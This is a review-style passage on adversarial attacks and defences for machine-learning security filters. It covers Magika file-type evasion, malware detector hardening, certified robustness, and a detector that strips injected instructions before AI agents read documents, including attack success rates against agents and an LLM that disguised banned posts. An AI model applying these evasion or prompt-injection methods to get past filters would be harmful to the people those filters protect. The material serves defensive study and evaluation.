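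Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to help identify the type of each attachment, so that it can send the file to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so an attacker could work out how to alter a file to fool it on their own computer, without sending Gmail any test messages. Researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing just 13 bytes in each. Gmail might then send a malicious PDF to a scanner designed for Windows programs. Getting a file sent to the wrong scanner is easier than disguising the malware from the right one.

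The 90% success rate is against Magika alone, and Gmail also looks for known malware and has other ways to identify files. The team did get some malware samples past the entire system. They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves, so this was a demonstration rather than a crime. Google has since deployed a more resistant version of Magika.

Language models may reduce the engineering costs that Berlin described. In EvoHarmBench, the 2026 test of Chinese moderation, a language model disguised banned posts without gradients or a human expert to choose the words. The test is evidence that attackers could do this, but it doesn't show whether they already do. If criminals adopt such tools, trial and error may become cheaper before calculated attacks become common.

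### Incident records and surveys

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The September 2025 version had 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November. In May 2026 MITRE announced that one of its projects had helped add more than 20 case studies, some of which may already be in the November total.

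This growth does not mean attacks became more frequent at the same rate, because MITRE has been extending the catalogue to cover language models and AI agents, and it accepts cases submitted by users. The catalogue includes researchers' demonstrations as well as criminal incidents. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence for its use. The grade "feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting. MITRE (2026) has since added a filter for these grades to the ATLAS website.

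One ATLAS case about criminals using adversarial examples against phishing detectors is not separate evidence, because its table of tactics exactly matches the one from Apruzzese and colleagues' 100 phishing pages. PromptRiskDB's copy, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, describes an "incident" in which adversarial examples turned up in a detector's logs. According to the case record, the pages evaded the model that compares appearances, but other parts of the system identified them as phishing.

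Surveys of practitioners provide little evidence about how often attacks happen. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several from 2020 to 2022. In one set of interviews, most developers did not understand the subject well enough to secure their systems, although a third felt insecure about it. When another team asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, the general response was "Why do so?" They may have been unconcerned because they had seen few attacks, or because they had no way to notice them.

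*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the assumptions behind six much-studied types of attack with how organisations use AI. It notes that researchers often test a model in isolation, whereas in practice the model is one part of a larger system. A survey limited to attacks on "the model" may therefore miss an attack like the one on Gmail, in which a model other than the malware scanner failed.

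### Why evasions are hard to count

The most effective attacks are the least likely to appear in the records, because a filter that fails to recognise a malicious file records it as harmless. The error is discovered only if someone reports the harm or another tool catches the file, and even then an investigator may not ask why the filter missed it.

Companies also choose what to publish. Microsoft and Sublime described campaigns that their products largely caught. After outsiders made the Cylance bypass public, BlackBerry disputed its scale. Draganovic and colleagues received a company's screenshots under a confidentiality agreement. Talos's count of malware containing messages to AI analysts covers only the samples it found.

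Even a recorded evasion may not show how the attacker chose the change. A phisher might blur a logo on a guess, after testing several versions, or because a program calculated that blurring would help. The blur might also come from careless copying. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They also call for forensic methods that could identify calculated changes.

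Their study allows a rough estimate for one detector. They found 100 apparently disguised pages among 4,600. At the same rate, the full queue of 9,174 would contain about 200, or at most about one in 1,000 of the hundreds of thousands of inputs the detector analysed that month. The estimate leaves out pages that the detector confidently got wrong and disguised pages that it blocked outright. The inputs also include harmless pages, so the estimate is not the share of phishing pages that contain a disguise.

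Simple evasion is common in spam, advertising, phishing and malware, sometimes appearing in millions of messages. No comparable figure exists for calculated attacks. The public record contains few or no confirmed criminal cases, but that would probably also be true if a small number of skilled attackers were using such attacks successfully.

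## How much do defences help, and how is that measured?

Records of real attacks are too limited to show which defences work, so researchers attack defended models and count how many inputs each model still classifies correctly. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by attacks and labelled correctly, has performed best in these tests.

### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every example:

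minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and L the loss, and the perturbation δ must stay within the budget. The problem has two levels. On the inner level, the attacker holds the model fixed and looks for the change that raises the loss most. On the outer level, the defender adjusts the model to lower that loss. One training step on images works as follows:

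1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the model's current parameters.
3. Calculate the model's loss on the attacked images, with their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Discard the attacked images and start again with the next batch, since the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

In the cat and dog classifier example, if the attacker can shift each cue by 0.02, the faint texture indicates the wrong animal almost every time, while ear shape still indicates the right one about 84% of the time. Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely on ear shape, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost 16 percentage points.

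Adversarial training only approximates the worst change to each training input, and a weak search for that change makes a network seem more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 using the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under that same attack, but none under an attack that takes many small steps.

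### Results on images

Mądry and colleagues had much more success in 2017 by training a network on images altered by a seven-step attack. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under attack.

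By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had raised robust accuracy at the same budget to 73.7%, with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). They used far larger networks and a lot of synthetic training data. ImageNet pictures are larger and have 1,000 possible labels, so researchers usually test them with half the budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reported 59.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet and 78.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Newer models may have passed these records.

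Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and its training set. They predicted that it would level off at about 90% on CIFAR-10, and that adding computing power alone would be an impractical way to improve much on their own result. From a small trial, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer look like their original label. The remaining ten percentage points may therefore be due more to how much the attack is allowed to change each image than to flaws in the classifiers.

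#### What the training costs

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. With a seven-step attack, each batch requires eight forward and backward passes through the network, seven to create the attack and one to update the parameters, compared with one pass each way in ordinary training.

The network also resists only the kind of change used in training. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting each of them by 8/255 produces about the same total squared change as turning a single pixel from black to white, but the training prepares the network only for the first. It also doesn't prepare the network for a sticker, a rotation or a heavy blur, which the advertisers on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo used.

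### Results on malware

Defences developed for images have had limited success when applied to malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that most of those borrowed from image research worked poorly, except for adversarial training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) had already trained a malware classifier by solving the two-level problem used in adversarial training. The classifier's inputs were lists of yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a certain function.

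Detectors that read a program's raw bytes are harder to train this way, because every attacked example should still run. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used three attacks on MalConv, the neural network that GAMMA also attacked. The first replaced instructions with equivalent ones. The second moved blocks of code within the file and filled the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The third added calculated bytes to the end of the file.

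The first attack originally took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data required 55,000 batches, each with four attacked programs and four unaltered ones, which were included to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. At the attack's original speed, one pass would have taken about 31 years. The team reduced this to between one and ten days by stopping each attack after a few rounds, making the software faster and dividing the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers.

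They then ran the attacks at full strength, with up to 200 rounds, on 100 malicious programs that were not in the detector's training data.

| Attack | Success before training | Best result after training on that attack | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Adding bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

Training on short attacks thus protected the detector well against much longer ones, but training on random changes of the same types did not. The detector missed 78% of the attacked programs after training on randomly moved code, compared with 13% after training on calculated changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a similar result with random noise on handwritten digits.

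Training on stronger attacks could also make the detector worse at catching unaltered malware. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the original detector caught 96% of it. Training on programs with up to 5% added bytes, instead of 1%, reduced that share to 17%. A training shortcut that changed the most influential bytes without ensuring that the program still worked lowered the success of all three attacks by 16 to 36 percentage points, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 86%. A follow-up study, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes the shortcut as promising but far less effective.

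The detector trained on all three attacks caught 91.2% of unaltered malware, about five percentage points less than the original detector. If the rates in the table held for all malware, it would catch about 72% of programs with added bytes, compared with 15% for the original. It would then catch more malware overall only if more than about 8% of malicious files had bytes added in this way, and nobody has a reliable figure for that share.

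Lucas and colleagues also tested the detectors on changes not used in training, such as renaming and adding file sections. The hardened detector recognised 49% of the altered programs, compared with 23% for the original.

#### Attackers with more options

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what happens when attackers go beyond the changes used in training. Replicant attacks Android malware detectors by adding pieces of code from harmless apps to malware, as Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on DREBIN did. A program learns by trial and error which pieces to add, and its strategy also works on malware it was not trained on.

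The team hardened seven detectors in 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new attacker against the current detector, then retrained the detector with every altered app that had evaded it added to the training data. Afterwards, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded with 9.9% of malicious apps on average. The older attack, which the training had not included, succeeded with 16.3%. When the team hardened the detectors with the older attack instead, Replicant still succeeded with 62.4%. The older attack kept choosing from the same few pieces of code, so the detectors learned to resist little else.

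In that test, both sides had the same stock of code pieces. When the researchers hardened the detectors with only half the stock, Replicant succeeded 8.7% of the time using the same half and 91.3% of the time using the full stock. The added pieces were of the same general kind, and a real attacker can collect new ones from any app store. A low success rate after adversarial training therefore measures resistance to a particular list of changes, which defenders have to keep extending.

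Hardening also lowered the detectors' average F1 score from 0.80 to 0.75 in the first month after training. Over three years, it raised the average slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30, perhaps because the altered apps gave the detectors more varied malware to learn from.

### Perturbing features instead of rewriting text

Producing good attacked examples takes a lot of work for text too, because each one must be readable and keep its meaning. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether a detector can be trained without them. Their detector protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. It removes sentences containing malicious instructions from a document before the agent reads it.

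The detector turns each sentence into 2,048 numbers. Half describe the sentence by itself, and half describe how much it changes the embedding of the user's request and the whole document. A sentence about a bank transfer may be normal in an invoice but out of place in a hotel review. A small neural network then uses the numbers to classify the sentence.

During adversarial training, the team changed these numbers directly:

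x̄ = x + clip(η + 1.25ε · sign(∇L))

Here x holds the numbers for a malicious sentence, η is a small random starting change, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The clip function keeps every change between −ε and ε, where ε is a quarter of the average size of the numbers in that half. The changed numbers may not correspond to any possible sentence. For comparison, the team also trained detectors on malicious sentences that a language model had reworded in advance.

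They then used another language model to rewrite the malicious instructions over six rounds, with the agent's responses as feedback. The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on two sets of tasks. The percentages in the first column are the weight given to attacked examples in training.

| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
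|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Changed numbers, 1% | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Changed numbers, 5% | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Reworded text, 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Reworded text, 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Changing the numbers worked almost as well as rewording the text, surprisingly, since the changes need little resemblance to language. But most of the protection came from the detector, before any adversarial training. On the harder AgentDyn tasks, a weight of 5% made the agent nearly useless, which also gave attackers few chances because the agent completed few tasks of any kind.

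The AgentDyn figures are noisy as well. Raising the ordinary detector's threshold should make it remove fewer sentences and so let the agent complete more tasks, but the share of completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. Differences of ten percentage points between rows may therefore be noise.

### Cleaning the input

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the input before the model receives it. Compressing pictures, rounding pixel values and normalising text all work this way. Purification uses a generative model, trained on ordinary pictures, to redraw the input. It usually adds random noise and then removes it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too.

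Rounding shows why this is less reliable than it sounds. Suppose a filter rounds brightness values to the nearest multiple of 16. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 103, both values round to 96 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises another pixel from 103 to 105, the values round to 96 and 112, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 16. An attacker who knows the rule can choose pixels with values near a rounding boundary, such as 104.

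Cleaning a program file is harder still, because the defence must identify which bytes matter. Lucas and colleagues describe earlier work in which setting all non-executable bytes to zero stopped many attacks that add bytes, with little loss of accuracy. An attacker can respond by obscuring which bytes are executable. When Lucas and colleagues hid a random 25% of the executable bytes from the detector, the code-moving attack's success rate fell from 86% to 65%, but detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 56%.

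#### A malware defence from 2025

Some defences apply heavy cleaning only to suspicious inputs. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a system that runs a neural network ten times on each file's features, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the ten answers differ widely, the system treats the file as uncertain, rounds its features more coarsely, and gives more weight to a second check based on simpler measurements, such as how often each byte value occurs.

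The paper reports that the defence reduced the average success rate of attacks from 72.3% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. The defence needed 1.76 times as much computation as an undefended detector. Adversarial training reduced attack success further, to 28.6%, but needed ten times the computation.

The 34.4% figure is doubtful. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran an adaptive attack that accounted for both the rounding and the randomness, and it succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Carlini and Wagner's standard attack. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard method, so the adaptive attack should have done at least as well. Its lower success rate suggests that the adaptive attack was badly tuned or stopped too early.

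The standard attack also looks weak. It normally succeeds on almost every input to an undefended neural network, but here it failed on more than a quarter of the files even without the defence. The main tests also altered the features rather than the files themselves. A separate test that aimed to keep the programs working checked the structure of the altered files, which is weaker evidence that they still work than running them would be.

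The paper also describes fixed thresholds as more robust than adaptive ones, but its table lists a higher attack success rate for fixed thresholds, 38.8% against 34.4%. It gives no false positive rate. If the test contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, 91% accuracy with 93% of malware detected implies that the system flagged about 11% of harmless files. The defence may still help, but these results can't establish how much.

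### Why defences look better in tests than they are

Rounding pixel values can defeat an attack without making the model more robust. As a pixel value rises, the rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so the gradient is zero except at the jumps. An attack that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow, even though a small change in the right place would still change the classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that researchers had often mistaken hidden gradients of this kind for real robustness.

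"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

Attackers can recover the gradient with fairly simple methods. If a defence rounds its input, the attacker keeps the rounding when getting the verdict but calculates the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as attackers do when preparing a recording to work in different rooms. The adaptive attack on the 2025 malware defence used both methods, so using the right technique does not guarantee a strong attack.

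In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences and got past all of them. Researchers already knew by then that they should test with adaptive attacks, and every one of the 13 defences had come with some attempt at one. No single method worked on every defence, so the team had to study how each one worked, find its weakest part and aim a suitable, often simple, attack at it.

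That kind of work takes expertise, and the people who build a defence have little incentive to break it. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore created AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Three follow gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses random search, which still works when the gradient is hidden. They tested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack makes results easier to compare, and the 73.7% on CIFAR-10 comes from it. But it is only a minimum standard, because it does not adapt to each defence.

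Defences for language models have the same problem. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that stronger adaptive attacks got past many of them.

Recent security studies show that how much a defence helps depends on the attacker. In the Replicant study, attackers trained before the detectors were hardened succeeded against the hardened versions 0.1% of the time. Attackers trained afresh against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, although the two tests covered somewhat different periods. The choice of attack can matter even more. One detector hardened with an older attack let through 7.8% of that attack's apps but 77.4% of Replicant's.

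An attack described as adaptive can also be weaker than a fixed one. Liu and colleagues tested ten defences besides their own detector on AgentDojo, and several appeared safer against rewritten instructions than against the fixed originals. For one defence, attack success fell from 53.8% to 22.9%. An attacker could keep the original wording, so the lower figure cannot be the worst case. The rates for Liu and colleagues' detector may also be too low.

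### Errors peculiar to security data

Because of concept drift, a fair test trains the detector only on files older than the test files. If researchers split the files at random, the detector may train on malware from 2024 and be tested on malware from 2022. It has then learned from later versions of the same malware families, which a detector in actual use could not do.

Detectors can score much worse on apps newer than their training data. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on apps from one year and tested them on later ones. Before any hardening, the average F1 score was 0.80 in the first month and 0.27 over three years. Splitting the apps at random rather than by date would have hidden most of that decline.

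An attack's measured success also depends on how much newer the malware is than the detector's training data. Replicant succeeded with 70% of malicious apps from the detectors' own training year, 79% from the following year and 95% from three years later. If one team tests its defence on malware from the training year and another uses malware from three years later, the second defence will look worse even if the two are equally good.

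Testing with an unrealistic share of malware gives a misleading picture of how often a detector's alerts are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If half the test files are malicious, about 99% of its alerts are correct. If 10% are malicious, as in the Replicant study, about 91% are correct. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about 8% are. Lucas and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, but they avoided most of this problem by reporting the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which does not depend on the share of malware.

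The way apps are labelled also affects the measured results. Researchers often call an app malicious if at least a set number of antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it. When McFadden and colleagues raised that minimum from two to four, Replicant's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

### What a credible test includes

A robust accuracy figure should be reported with the attack budget, the accuracy on unaltered inputs and, for a security tool, the false positive rate at the same threshold. An attack success rate doesn't give the overall detection rate by itself, because many studies attack only malware that the detector already caught. If a detector catches 80% of unaltered malware and an attack then hides 10% of those samples, the detector catches 72% overall, not 90%.

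A test of a defence needs at least one attack designed for that defence, along with several standard ones, and it should count the defence as failing on an input if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a detector on 30% of files. If they succeed on the same files, the detector resists both attacks on 70% of files, but if they succeed on entirely different files, it resists both on only 40%. The average success rate is 30% in either case, so it doesn't show this difference.

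A few checks can reveal that an attack is too weak to test a defence. Its success rate should rise as larger changes are allowed, and approach 100% when the attacker may change everything. Running the attack for more steps should not lower that rate. An attack with full knowledge of the filter should do at least as well as one that sees only its verdicts, and random search should not find successful changes that a gradient attack misses. If any check fails, researchers should fix the attack before crediting the defence.

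Security tests also need altered files that still run and altered messages that people can still understand. They should include kinds of change that the defender did not use in training, and the training data should be older than the test data. Researchers should publish the model and code so that others can attack it. Even then, the result is only an upper bound on the model's resistance, since someone may later find a better attack. Proofs can rule out a better attack, but only for changes within a stated limit.

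## Can resistance to small changes be proven?

Testing a classifier with attacks shows only that it withstood the changes someone tried. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits, so nobody can check them all. Certified robustness is instead a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's classification of a particular input.

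Resistance is easy to prove for a linear classifier, because the weights and the perturbation budget determine the largest change in score that any permitted perturbation can cause. If that change is 0.5, no permitted perturbation can bring an image that scores 0.6 above the threshold down to it.

Proving resistance is much harder for deep networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods, which determine whether a successful change exists, had not scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Other methods calculate, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the permitted changes could produce. These ranges are often too wide, so the methods may fail to certify an input even when no permitted change would succeed.

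Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no change within a stated limit would alter its answer. True robust accuracy is at least this high and at most the accuracy measured under attack. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 45% and is 60% accurate under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

### Voting on noisy copies

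Randomised smoothing works with a network of any design, because the proof uses only the network's answers. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that researchers had made work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified each picture as follows:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Classify the noisy copy with the network.
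3. Repeat with fresh noise and count the labels. They used 100 copies to pick the leading label and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes.
4. Calculate p, a cautious lower bound on that share. If p is above one half, return the label and a safe radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The network trains on noisy pictures so that it can recognise them, but the guarantee comes from the vote. With two classes, the radius is

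radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the vote. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a picture get the label "explicit". An attacker's change moves the centre of this cloud of copies. Cohen and colleagues show that the votes fall fastest if the network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. That boundary must be 1.28σ from the original picture, because it cuts off 10% of the cloud. After a change of size d, the share of votes for "explicit" is still at least

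Φ(1.28 − d/σ)

In the worst possible network, the winning answer's share of the vote falls to 75% for a change of 0.3 and reaches 50% only at 0.64. Any other network with the same vote before the change would keep at least as large a share. Nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the vote alone, because the real network might be the worst one.

#### What the radius means for a picture

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by five steps each. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture equally can change each by less than half a step.

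A change of one full step to every value has a size of about 1.5, so the guarantee does not cover it. The attack that hid explicit pictures from commercial filters could change each value by up to eight steps. In a picture with these dimensions, that change can have a size of up to 12, which is 19 times the guaranteed radius.

More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

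| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites a later result of 71% at a radius of 0.5. Newer methods may have passed that figure too.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time. At that speed, a service that received a million pictures a day would need almost 1,300 processors. A filter needs far fewer copies if it only returns a label and doesn't calculate the radius. Labelling a picture with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of pictures. Using 10,000 copies reduced that share to 1%.

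An attacker can cause such failures on purpose by altering a picture until it is just inside the radius. There, the correct label may have barely more than half the votes, a lead too narrow for a small sample to confirm. A filter that lets through every picture it cannot label would let the altered picture through, even though the proof is correct.

Smoothing can also certify a mistaken verdict, such as when the network confidently labels an explicit picture harmless. And because the estimate of p relies on random sampling, each of Cohen and colleagues' certificates had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

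### Proofs for files and text

Distance measures designed for pixel values do not suit program files. Adding 0.07 to a byte does not give a valid byte, and inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts all the others, so the new file differs from the original at almost every position. Researchers therefore limit the attacker in other ways, for example to changing one stretch of the file or making a fixed number of edits.

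#### Pieces that vote

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues divide a file into pieces of equal size, classify each piece separately and take the majority verdict. The proof of resistance depends on how many pieces the attacker can alter. DRSM, published by Shoumik Saha and colleagues the same year, is a closely related method.

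Suppose a classifier labels 80 of a file's 100 pieces "malicious" and 20 "harmless", and the majority label decides the verdict. If an attacker overwrites a stretch that touches four pieces, the count is at worst 76 to 24, so the verdict cannot change. The system can classify every piece instead of a random sample, so the certificate holds with certainty.

Adding material to the end of the file creates new pieces, each of which might add a "harmless" vote. If the original vote was 80 to 20 for "malicious", 30 new pieces would make it 80 to 50, and 60 would produce a tie. At 10 kilobytes per piece, a tie would take 600 kilobytes of added material. GAMMA, the method that adds sections of harmless programs to malware, added 935 kilobytes on average in its most successful test against MalConv. A majority vote also seems poorly suited to detecting a short piece of malicious code inserted into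 a large harmless program, since most of the pieces really are harmless.

#### Random deletion

Huang and colleagues' method deletes bytes at random, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. Its guarantee covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes up to a set number. The proof is simplest for replacements. If the method deletes each byte with probability q, it deletes all r replaced bytes with probability qʳ. When that happens, the remaining bytes are the same as without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the share of "malicious" votes by at most 1 − qʳ.

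For example, suppose the system deletes 99.5% of the bytes and 98% of the votes are "malicious". Replacing 130 bytes can lower that share by at most 48 percentage points, to just over 50%, so the verdict stays "malicious". With an ordinary majority rule, the system has to delete more than 99% of the bytes to certify as many as 128 edits. At 99.5% deletion, the classifier sees only about 500 bytes of a 100,000-byte file in each vote.

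When applied to MalConv, the method achieved 91% certified accuracy at 128 edits, using on the order of 1,000 classifications per file. Checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ classifications. Huang and colleagues also let the defender flag a file with less than half the votes, which raises the certified limit for malware but lowers it for harmless files. This trade-off makes sense because few attackers want harmless software to be flagged.

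A limit of 128 bytes is useful against small, targeted edits. It would cover a change of 13 bytes, which was enough to fool Gmail's file-type model, but not the hundreds of kilobytes that GAMMA adds. Huang and colleagues adapted the method to count whole machine instructions instead of bytes, which lets the limit cover larger changes. The defence also reduced the success of several published attacks in tests, but unlike the proven limit, that result could change with a better attack.

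#### Changed words

The deletion proof works for any sequence, so a filter could apply it to words. Suppose the filter deletes 80% of the words in a message before each vote, and 95% of the votes are "abusive". The same calculation guarantees the verdict against two changed words but not three. In a 50-word message, each vote would depend on about ten words.

Removing "not" from "I will not hurt you" turns it into a threat, but a certificate covering one deletion requires the filter to give both sentences the same verdict. The certificate does not cover a paraphrase that changes every word of the threat, even though the paraphrase may still be a threat.

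Other proofs cover a list of permitted rewrites, such as particular substitutions. Huang and colleagues describe one that can also cover insertions and deletions, but it is practical only for small sets of rules and one type of network. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness for language among the field's critical research gaps.

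### Scores that cannot fall

Attackers often add harmless material to malware to evade detection. A monotone classifier guarantees resistance to additions of any size, because its score can never fall when a feature increases.

The proof for a linear classifier takes two lines. Let every weight w be zero or more, and let an addition change the features from x to x′, with no feature decreasing. Then

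score(x′) − score(x) = w₁(x₁′ − x₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ′ − xₙ) ≥ 0

because no term in the sum is negative. In the three-word spam filter, "meeting" had a weight of −2. If the filter had to give it a weight of zero, "claim your prize" would score 5 however many times the spammer added "meeting".

The features must also be ones that adding material to a file cannot reduce, such as the number of Windows functions a program imports. The proportion of the file that looks encrypted is unsuitable, because adding ordinary data lowers it.

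Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, reviewed 13 categories of features and kept the eight that they thought attackers could easily change in only one direction, at least in part. They reversed some features to meet this condition. For example, a malware author can easily remove a digital signature but should find it hard to get one from a trusted company, so the researchers used the absence of a trusted signature as the feature.

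The study used data on more than 1.1 million Windows programs, training on older scans and testing on newer ones. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary detector using all the features. If additions always defeated the ordinary detector, the monotone one would catch more malware overall once about 17% of malicious files contained them.

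Defenders can use the monotone and ordinary detectors together. Incer and colleagues also flagged a file if either detector did, with stricter thresholds to keep the false positive rate at about 1%. The pair caught 73% of malware. The monotone detector caught 56%, and no permitted change could hide those files. An attacker might still evade the ordinary detector on the other 17%.

#### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

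Microsoft adopted the idea in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and had three monotone models in use by mid-2019. These models detected less malware overall than its ordinary classifiers, so Microsoft ran both kinds together. Microsoft reported that one monotone model blocked malware missed by everything else on an average of 200,000 devices a month, but it did not publish the models' detection or false positive rates.

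Microsoft's experience also casts doubt on one of Incer and colleagues' assumptions, because some criminals had obtained trusted signatures by impersonating legitimate businesses. The ransomware LockerGoga carried one such signature. Microsoft's monotone models did not use signatures. They were also designed to resist additions like the video-game text that had got malware past Cylance's product that summer.

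#### Keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. Their detector for Android apps, MalSets, starts from a set of strings, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses it contains. It works in three stages:

1. A text model converts each string into numbers, including strings that never appeared in the training data.
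2. A small neural network turns those numbers into 200 signals for each string. For each signal, the detector keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the app.
3. A linear classifier with no negative weights adds up the 200 highest values.

If one string gives a signal of 0.9, adding a thousand strings that give 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9, but would pull an average down almost to 0.1. A sum would also be monotone if no signals were negative, but many weak signals could then make a large harmless app look suspicious. In the tests, using a sum lowered the F1 score by about 0.02.

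The test used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, of which about 10% were malware. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the first year's apps, updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps and measured its performance over the last 30 months. Each of the five attacks could add at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table shows F1 scores. The strongest attack had full knowledge of the detector.

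| Detector | No attack | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, with altered apps used in the monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Same design, negative weights allowed | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Monotone decision trees | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary decision trees | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

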